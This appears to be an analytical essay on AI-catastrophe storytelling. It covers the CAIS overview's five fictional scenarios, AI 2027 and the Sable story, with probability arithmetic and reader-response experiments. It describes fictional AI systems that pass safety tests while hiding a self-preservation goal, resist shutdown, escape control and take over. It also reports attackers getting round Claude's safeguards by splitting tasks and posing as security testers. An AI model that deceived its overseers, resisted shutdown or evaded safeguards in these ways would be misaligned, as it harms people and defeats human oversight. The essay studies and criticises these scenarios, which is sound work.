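*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) used records of individual trades to show that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

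The overview describes the crash as an "error in an automated system" that amplified ordinary fluctuations, which doesn't fit the regulators' findings very well. The sale was exceptionally large, and the selling program followed its owners' instructions. The unusual trigger makes the case less frightening, but it is also more frightening because testing each program separately would not have revealed a fault. People could also exploit the loop. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with large orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

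### From a flash crash to a flash war

Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which two countries' automated defences would react to each other until a small error became a large conflict. They use the idea again in their story about automated warfare. They acknowledge that the market recovered quickly from its flash crash and that countries might not recover quickly from a war.

The two cases share a mechanism. If each hostile act provokes *r* further acts on average, one mistaken act leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − r) acts, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Nobody knows what *r* would be for rival armed forces, but it depends partly on how their systems are designed. A system that always responds with a little less force than was used against it would let the exchange die out, provided the other side can see that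 the response is smaller.

Markets also had several protections in 2010 that armies lack:

| Protection | Market in 2010 | Two armies | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | The exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover | No authority stands above both sides | Delays that each side builds into its own systems |
| Reversal | Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices | Nobody can undo a missile strike | Automatic responses that do no lasting damage, such as jamming |
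| Opposing pressure | Low prices attracted buyers | Damage invites retaliation | None that is reliable |
| Shared information | Everyone could see the prices | Each side hides its forces and intentions | Hotlines and agreed signals |

The pause matters most, and a country can adopt one without its rival's consent. Its willingness to do so depends on what it could lose by waiting. Radchenko notes that both superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, where they could survive a first strike, and he thinks this made the two countries less anxious. A government with such weapons can wait for confirmation before it retaliates. A ship defending itself against an incoming missile cannot wait, so a flash war is more plausible between ships, drones or computer networks than between nuclear arsenals. Such a war could still become nuclear later, but by then people would have had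 some time to act.

Trading algorithms interact all day, so their owners see many small failures. Rival weapons systems rarely interact in peacetime, so there are fewer chances for an accident, but also fewer chances to discover a dangerous feedback loop before a crisis.

An agreed signal helps only if word of it reaches the crews. The United States had told Moscow that its ships would drop four or five harmless charges as a signal to surface, but the Soviet captains later said they never received the message. Peace News writes that B-59 did receive it, though the crew could hardly tell practice charges from real ones. In Plokhy's account, the destroyer Cony succeeded with a much simpler signal, an apology for the plane's behaviour flashed by lamp.

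## What the short fictional stories add

The flash war appears again in "Automated Warfare", one of the five short stories in the CAIS overview. Historians can't check a story against documents and witnesses, as they can accounts of the submarine B-59, so its value depends on whether the events fit together and on what readers conclude from them.

### The five plots

In "Bioterrorism", a startup builds an AI model for designing medicines and shares it with approved researchers, but someone leaks it. An extremist group has tried for years to create a deadly virus but lacks the skill. With the model's help it succeeds, and millions of people die.

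In "Automated Warfare", new weapons leave armed forces so little time to respond that their leaders reluctantly give AI systems control over retaliation. Then one system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone understands what caused it.

In "Autonomous Economy," the harm develops without a villain or an accident. Companies automate to keep up with their rivals, and people gradually lose the skills to run things themselves. They also grow attached to AI companions, and some campaign for AI rights. The systems that are hardest to remove spread the most, and eventually they pursue their own goals at people's expense.

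In "Treacherous Turn", a company tests a new system for bad behaviour and retrains it until it passes. But the system has only learned how to pass and still has a goal of preserving itself. It is helpful until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. Then it secures its hardware and stops cooperating.

"Weak Safety Culture" is the most realistic of the five. A company hires a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the company's last model was worryingly good at hacking and that the safeguards won't be enough for a better one. The other executives reply that competitors do much less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After the release, a fairly inexperienced hacker uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no deeper changes.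 The officer asks to delay the next model, but the chief executive answers that everything turned out fine last time. The officer resigns and stays silent because of a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the company. Terrorists then use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

### "Weak Safety Culture", step by step

The plot has roughly six steps, and the support for them is uneven:

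| Step | Support | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The risk officer warns that the safeguards won't hold | Evidence: engineers gave specific warnings before Challenger and Three Mile Island | Why the regulation that created the officer's job gives nobody power to stop a release |
| 2. The executives go ahead | Evidence: Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers | The board, the regulator and other staff who share the officer's worry |
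| 3. The model gets a beginner deep into a bank's network | Assumption, when the overview appeared in 2023 | Whether the bank's defenders also use AI |
| 4. The executives treat the failed attack as reassurance, and the officer leaves quietly | Evidence for the first half: NASA's managers reacted to scorched O-rings in much the same way | Journalists, and colleagues who might talk to them |
| 5. Terrorists use the next model to steal weapons secrets | Assumption | Whether outsiders can reach the networks that hold such secrets |
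| 6. The secrets spread before anyone can contain them | Assumption | Who has the money, materials and skill to use them |

The evidence mostly supports the steps about managers, which could happen at any company with a dangerous product. The steps that turn bad management into a threat to the world depend on AI capabilities that were assumptions in 2023. The biggest jump is from a beginner who uses one model and fails to rob a bank to terrorists who use a second model and succeed against a government. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain what the second model can do that the first couldn't.

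The company has a risk officer because of regulation, but no regulator reacts when the model helps someone attack a bank. The plot depends on this, because a regulator who ordered an audit after the arrest could have ended the story there. The story also stops before anyone is hurt. To meet the overview's own definition of a catastrophe, it would need a seventh step in which someone turns the stolen information into a weapon and uses it.

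### Stories, scenarios, forecasts and thought experiments

A story tells one series of events, usually with characters, and it only has to make sense. A scenario describes a possible future so that people can test their plans against it. Planners usually write several and state the assumptions behind each. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen and by when, ideally with a probability, so that people can check it against what happens. A thought experiment leaves out distracting details to isolate one principle, and can be useful even if it describes something impossible.

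The CAIS overview contains thought experiments as well as stories. In one, taken from Stuart Russell, a machine's only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. In another, a new kind of human never dies of old age, produces adult offspring for a few thousand dollars, and thinks 30 percent faster each year. After ten years these people would think almost fourteen times as fast, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that they would eventually have more influence over the future than everyone else.

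A good objection would be that AI systems differ from these people in some way that affects who ends up in charge, for example because AI systems need chips and electricity that humans control. Objecting that no such people exist would be pointless. Likewise, someone who calls "Autonomous Economy" a bad prediction is judging the story as a forecast, though it was not presented as one.

### Stories with and without dates

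The CAIS stories begin with phrases such as "Sometime in the future" and contain almost no numbers, apart from the millions of deaths in "Bioterrorism". This vagueness avoids false precision, but it also means that no event could show that a story was wrong or behind schedule.

The stories by Critch and Russell have no dates either, but some of their mechanisms are precise enough to test. In "The Cynical Email Helper", an email program suggests replies and privately explains why each is a good idea. It learns from which suggestions users send, and they send more when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone, so the program gradually learns to make people anxious and secretive. A real company could check for this within weeks by varying the explanations at random and comparing how often people send the suggestions. The company in the story wishes it had asked users, "how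 are you feeling about your email today?"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a much longer story in its middle section. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable, which develops aims of its own and hides them. Sable escapes the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect events to follow this path. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, where anyone can predict the winner but not the moves. On that view the details hardly matter, because thousands of other paths would end the same way. The story can't establish that claim, which depends on the argument in the rest of the book.

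AI 2027 is the most specific of these works. Five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and gives figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. AI systems take over the company's research during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings: one in which the race continues and AI kills humanity, and another in which the United States slows down and people stay in control.

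Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues call the scenario in *The AI 2027 Report* (2025) their "best guess". When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced it, they called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". Both can be true, because even the most likely of a million detailed futures is very unlikely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the research podcast AXRP, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through a specific hypothesis, even an improbable one. He says the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, meaning the date Kokotajlo thought events were equally likely to come before or after.

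| Work | Dates and numbers | Ending | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CAIS stories | Almost none | Catastrophe, or close to it | An argument that one step couldn't follow from another |
| TASRA's seven stories | A few numbers, no dates | Mostly social harm, once possible extinction | Experiments on some of the mechanisms |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Some technical detail | Extinction | Mainly a flaw in the book's separate argument |
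| AI 2027 | Many of both | Extinction or survival | Measurements, month by month |

### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

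| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, by the authors' estimate |

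The software score was the clearest miss. It started at 72 percent and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points the scenario required. The business predictions did better, but these grades change with time. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and the valuation had more or less caught up.

The 65 percent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging all the predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made their own scenario look worse. They had also made a mistake in a published graph. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the speed their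 model implied, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown on the graph.

Another prediction failed because its starting point was wrong. AI 2027 estimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. METR then ran a randomized trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, told a reader that its estimate would have been lower if it had known about that study.

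If a scenario gives dates, its authors can use such errors to revise its forecast. In AI 2027, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

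Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that post highly but lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as the post predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't arrive. This is an impressive record for a five-year prediction, but many people make predictions, and the ones who do well get the attention.

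The good grades are also weak evidence for how AI 2027 ends. They cover the first nine months, when the scenario stayed close to trends that were already visible, and Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one of their successes was "an easy one". The extinction ending depends on AI systems that hide their aims from the people who train them. As a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo commented, nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Even if every benchmark prediction were correct, people could still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people expect it to take longer because they think benchmarks measure it poorly, not because they expect lower scores.

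### What a story is good for

Some people dismiss AI catastrophe because they can't imagine how it would happen. A story can answer them by describing a series of events in which each could lead to the next. The argument then shifts from whether catastrophe is possible to whether a particular step is likely. A story is still weaker than an existence proof, which needs a real case.

Writing out a path to catastrophe step by step can also reveal an unnoticed assumption. In "The Indulging Advice Bot", by Critch and Russell, a chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month trial. It often tells users to "get some distance from their stressors", advice that few would act on alone. After the public release, groups of friends get the same advice at the same time, encourage one another, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial had not recruited groups of friends. The developers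 had assumed that the effect on society would be the sum of the effects on individuals. A company can respond by testing products on groups, whether or not it believes the rest of the story.

Stories also help critics to be specific. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls AI 2027 "way off" and makes rival predictions, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. The AI 2027 scenario depends on that self-improvement, so by early 2028 people should have a fair idea of who was right. The CAIS stories can't be tested as clearly, but a critic of "Treacherous Turn" can at least say which event is doubtful: that training produces a lasting goal of self-preservation, that the company's tests miss it, or that nobody can shut the system down later.

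### Invented evidence and good stories

People can also come to believe things from a story that gives no evidence for them. Yudkowsky (2007) complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people respond by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They know these are fiction but still reason from them as if they were past cases. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the world from statements that someone invented and selected to make fiction.

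Hendrycks and colleagues first argue that competition will push armed forces to automate, and then tell a story in which it does. The story repeats the argument, so a reader who becomes more confident because the plot runs smoothly is counting the same argument twice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, "good-story bias", in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that would make good stories. "Treacherous Turn" has a villain who waits for the right moment, and "Weak Safety Culture" has a prophet whom nobody believes. Anthropic's real breaches in 2026 began less dramatically, with a misunderstanding about an internet connection.

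This bias can also make people underestimate a danger. A disaster that killed everyone quickly and without warning would leave no time for a plot, so it may seem less plausible than it is. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust how we rank the dangers, but it doesn't show that we overestimate the total risk.

Yudkowsky co-wrote the story of Sable eighteen years after his essay. The story doesn't necessarily contradict the essay, since he and Soares present it as one possible path. But readers may remember the plot and forget the caution at the start.

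One safeguard is to write the opposite story in equal detail. In "Weak Safety Culture", the attack on the bank could instead frighten the regulator into ordering an audit, after which the company delays its next model and a rival overtakes it. This version is at least as coherent as the original. AI 2027 does something similar with its two endings. The CAIS overview shows how disaster could happen, but its "positive visions" only describe a world where companies are careful and AI is under control, without explaining how that world came about.

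### Why detail lowers the odds and more routes raise them

A story comes true only if everything in it happens. Suppose each of the six steps in "Weak Safety Culture" has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. Someone who found every step likely could easily think the story was likely too, although it would fail about three times in four. If the missing seventh step, the use of a weapon, also had an 80 percent chance, the total would fall to 21 percent. If that step had a 10 percent chance, the total would be less than 3 percent.

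Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to happen exactly as told, though it does not always make the harm less likely. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the hacker would choose a bank, specifying a bank halves the chance of that exact story. But the company could learn the same false lesson from a failed attack on a hospital. So the improbability of a detailed story is a poor reason to dismiss the danger it illustrates.

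Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic as well. Splitting the same plot into twelve steps and giving each an 80 percent chance cuts its overall probability to 7 percent. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Later steps often become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, executives who have ignored one warning will probably ignore the next. If the six steps have chances of 80, 85, 90, 95, 95 and 95 percent, the whole story has a 52 percent chance.

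The calculation for several routes to catastrophe works in the other direction, because only one of them has to happen. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. Every one of the ten stories could be very unlikely, and a reader could be right to reject each as a prediction, while the overall risk was still far too high to ignore. This is the best argument for a collection of stories over a single one.

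But the routes in the overview are not independent. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how one risk can lead to another. In one example, a race between companies leads one of them to spend less on security, its model leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. Routes with a common cause also tend to happen together or not at all. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case each of the ten routes has a 10 percent chance, and that otherwise none can happen. Each route still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 13 percent, rather than the 18 percent it would be if they were independent. It would be only 2 percent if all ten always happened together, and 20 percent if no two ever could.

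Shared causes also make prevention easier. In both "Autonomous Economy" and "Treacherous Turn", people come to rely on AI too heavily to switch it off. Keeping hospitals and power grids able to run without it would interrupt both stories. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend that companies not deploy AI in critical infrastructure if shutting it down would be too disruptive.

### How imagining a future changes judgement

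Psychologists have found that people don't follow this arithmetic well. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper, "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning". People commit it when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone, which can't be true.

One of their studies involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the experts'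 estimate because it supplied a reason for the suspension.

Each group of experts saw only one version, so no single expert contradicted himself. That makes the study more relevant to overviews of AI risk, whose readers also see the detailed version without the plain one. "Terrorists steal weapons secrets with the help of AI" must be at least as probable as the story "Weak Safety Culture", but it may well seem less probable to someone who reads it without the plot.

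The same paper also reports a partial remedy, which is to ask about numbers of people instead of percentages. Researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25 percent did. An author could apply this by asking readers to imagine 100 AI companies and estimate how many the story would still describe after each step.

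Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than people who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll found a similar result in a second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, and participants in both experiments received no new information.

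The effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the vague ones made them think it less likely. If this carries over to AI, "Weak Safety Culture" should raise a reader's estimate of the risk more than "Autonomous Economy" because its meetings are easier to picture, regardless of how likely either story is.

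Working through detailed scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which specialists considered several possible futures for Canada or Japan, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. Their probabilities added up to roughly 100 percent before the exercise, as they should, but to well over 100 percent after they had worked through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who were usually better forecasters than the "hedgehogs" with one big idea. The foxes could see how each future might happen and gave all of them extra probability.

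Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect with past events. They asked experts how the Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended more violently, and those who considered specific violent endings rated a violent ending as more probable.

Vivid stories can have a large effect on a reader's estimate of total risk. If they raised the estimate for each of ten independent routes to catastrophe from 2 percent to 4 percent, the estimated chance of at least one happening would rise from 18 percent to 34 percent. A reader can check this total by also estimating the chance that none of the routes happens and making sure the two add up to 100 percent.

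Leaving stories out causes the opposite error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a category for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of cases in that category. When the researchers removed several branches, the share should have risen to about 47 percent, but people hardly noticed what was missing and put it at only 14 percent. Readers of five stories could likewise underestimate the dangers that nobody wrote a story about, so the experiments don't show whether a collection of stories makes people too worried or not worried enough.

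### When part of a story comes true

Several events since 2023 resemble steps in the CAIS stories. The closest resemblance is to the contract that silences the risk officer. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo was among those who had refused. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

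The story also differs from the real case in important ways. Hendrycks and colleagues left out journalists and outspoken coworkers, and in their story the agreement works and the public never finds out that anyone was worried. In reality, journalists found out about the agreements, and the company dropped them within days. That same month Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

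In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got around the safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to do security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said a few of the attempted break-ins had succeeded.

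This campaign supports the assumption that people can turn a company's model against governments despite its safeguards. But Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which presumably had skilled hackers already, so it doesn't show that AI can help inexperienced terrorists do the same. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so its users had to check the results. Anthropic itself noticed the campaign and shut down the accounts, while the fictional company learns of the theft too late.

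The best test of a step in "Bioterrorism" did not support the story. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of basic biology tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. This is a difference of about one person, too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

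The result gives reason to doubt that AI models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into capable laboratory workers. It also shows that going from good instructions to successful work, which "Bioterrorism" covers in one sentence, can be a serious obstacle. It doesn't refute the story, because the group in it has years of practice and a specialized model, and AI has improved since the trial.

When one step comes true, the whole story becomes a little more likely. If each of the six steps in "Weak Safety Culture" had an 80 percent chance and one has now happened, the story's probability rises from 26 percent to 33 percent. The increase is small because the step was already likely. It could be even smaller for the non-disparagement agreements, since many companies use them and never cause a disaster.

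Matches are also easy to find afterwards. The five stories contain dozens of details and have no deadlines. If 30 of those details each had an independent 10 percent chance of matching some event within three years, the chance of at least one match would be 96 percent, even if the stories were wrong about everything important. A fair test would require listing the steps in advance, deciding what would count as a match and by when, and reporting the misses too.

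## How readers responded

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they included the five stories "to help readers conceptualize" the processes in each chapter. A story can do this without being evidence, and it can also frighten readers without helping them understand. Nobody seems to have tested whether the CAIS overview helps readers understand or only frightens them. But researchers have tested related material, from news headlines to an hour-long public event, on more than 14,000 people.

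### The press, a forum and a textbook

An early news report on the overview, FOX6's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023), covers the four sources of risk in order. Hendrycks told the reporter that he hoped the paper would be useful to government leaders. The article describes the Tokyo subway attack, the flipped reward sign at OpenAI, and the Soviet factories that made useless nails to meet a quota, but none of the five invented stories.

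The article gives little detail about Challenger and Chernobyl except that engineers already understood rockets and reactors when the disasters happened. It doesn't explain what went wrong in either case, so readers who didn't already know the history learned only that AI belongs on a list with famous disasters. The reporter did correct the overview's mistake about forecasts by writing that experts underestimate how quickly breakthroughs arrive.

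Hendrycks also posted the paper in instalments on an online forum where many members already follow AI risk. Nobody there commented on the instalment that discusses Challenger and Chernobyl and includes the story "Weak Safety Culture". Perhaps these readers agreed with it or already knew its arguments.

The best-known criticism that summer targeted talk of extinction in general. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. This objection applies more to the overview's fictional stories than to its historical cases, such as Chernobyl, which actually happened.

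A companion textbook uses the same cases. A review question in its section *Organizational Risks* asks for two catastrophic accidents that involved neither competitive pressure nor malicious intent. The model answer is Challenger, caused by "organizational negligence, not competition", and Chernobyl, caused by poor safety protocols and an inadequately prepared crew. The historical record supports the claim about Challenger only if "competition" means a close race with a rival, so a student who brought up NASA's promises to its customers would contradict the answer key despite being right about the history. The model answer also omits the design flaws of the Chernobyl reactor.

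Nobody seems to have published a study of what students remember from these cases, or of how readers react to the overview's own disasters and stories. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other messages about AI.

### Four kinds of response

A reader can respond to a warning in at least four ways, and researchers often treat one as a sign of another:

| Response | Usual measure | How it can change alone |
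|---|---|---|
| Attention | Web searches, news coverage, where people rank AI among important problems | A shocking headline can attract readers who don't believe it |
| Concern | Ratings of worry or seriousness | Picturing one victim can raise worry about an event that still seems unlikely |
| Estimated probability | A percentage, often before and after reading | A reader can go from 20 percent to 10 percent and stay just as worried |
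| Support for policy | Agreement with a proposal, or signing a petition | Someone can want AI companies audited because of jobs or privacy |

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Before reading anything, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger gets too much publicity and still want engineers to work on it. But asking only one of the questions would have given a very different picture of expert opinion.

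### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

If the *Nature* editorial was right, people who read about extinction might become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain.

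Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about AI's existential risks, another's about its immediate risks, and the third's about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third, they also rated how likely the outcome is within ten years and how great its impact would be.

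The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A distraction effect would also show up as lower ratings for immediate harms:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
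| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. The two impact results still average a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a slight distraction remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

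These ratings are a limited test of distraction because a person can give every risk a 10, whereas a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

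*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the argument into steps and finds weaknesses in them. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction has drawn hype and investment to AI, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms. Executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves, however, could well be a distraction. Deciding this would take evidence about budgets and legislative calendars, which a survey experiment can't provide.

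### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led an experiment with material much more like the overview's stories than headlines are. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the harm in statistics.

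Participants rated their concern before and after reading, and every story raised it. The versions with a single victim raised it by only about 0.06 points more on the rating scale. Readers also found those versions more vivid, which accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points in the researchers' analysis. Chance could easily explain the rest. The researchers also measured whether readers felt the risk was easier to control, but that feeling made almost no difference.

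The researchers randomly assigned which version each person read, but they couldn't assign how vivid that person found it. Some readers may have called a story vivid because it upset them, rather than being upset because it was vivid. Vividness is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it.

The story readers found most compelling was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped design. It was also the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. A nerve agent is a more frightening subject than a deepfake, so their preference doesn't show that fiction is more persuasive than fact.

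If the result carries over to the CAIS overview, readers could easily be more disturbed by the seven deaths in the Challenger disaster than by the millions in the fictional story "Bioterrorism". None of the story's victims has a name, but Hendrycks and colleagues introduce Challenger through Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher whom NASA had chosen from more than 10,000 applicants, and the schoolchildren who watched her launch on television.

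Vivid material can also influence which dangers people discuss. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make an AI takeover very easy to talk about. The academic added that a takeover isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

### Changing people's estimates

Readers' concern is fairly easy to raise, but their probability estimates seem harder to change. The research group AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a second estimate.

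In the first poll, counterarguments appeared beneath each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling.

AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, for an average rise of about 1.3 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one poll in fifteen. So the arguments had at most a small effect, and its direction seems to have depended on whether brief counterarguments were included.

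The polls also included a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. A reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that it is a good argument about music. People's estimates were more sensible than their ratings, since the control ranked third from last at raising them.

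The argument from expert opinion came last. It included expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5 percent, while participants had started with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. Participants who trusted the experts and had started with a higher estimate had good reason to lower it. They may have been responding reasonably, even if an advocate might count this as a failure to persuade.

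People also gave lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1 percent" than when they typed a number or used a slider. The estimates seem to depend partly on the answer format, so a shift of one or two percentage points doesn't mean much.

Longer exposure may change people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 in the audience, who completed surveys both before and after the event.

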